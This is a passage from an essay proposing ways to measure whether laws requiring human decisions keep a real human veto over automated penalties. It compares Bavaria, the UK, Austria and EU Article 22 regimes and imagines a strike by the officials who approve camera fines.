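Recent legal changes make it possible to test whether human-decision rules delay the loss of the human veto. Researchers could compare Bavaria, which now lets machines make discretionary decisions, with German states that do not. They could also compare the UK since February 2026 with EU countries that still have the old Article 22, or Austria before and after its new law takes effect. The useful measures are the number of officials per thousand penalties, the share of penalties that no official examined, and how long agencies wait before letting software do a job alone once it is able to. If the rules work, agencies bound by them should still have clearly more staff per penalty after three to five years. If those agencies have as few people approving batches as enormous as those elsewhere, the rules have kept human decision-makers in name only.

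Such comparisons would need to allow for budgets, trade unions and the age of each agency's computers, any of which can slow automation regardless of the law. The evidence so far is thin and mixed. Finland's transport agency still passes some cases to officials because of the law, but the EU's rule for the police has not noticeably affected data analysis in Germany.

A strike by the officers who approve camera fines would test the collective veto more directly. If they stopped work for a week and the notices kept going out, the veto would already be gone, whatever the statute required. If the notices stopped, the next question would be how many days the government needed to restart them.
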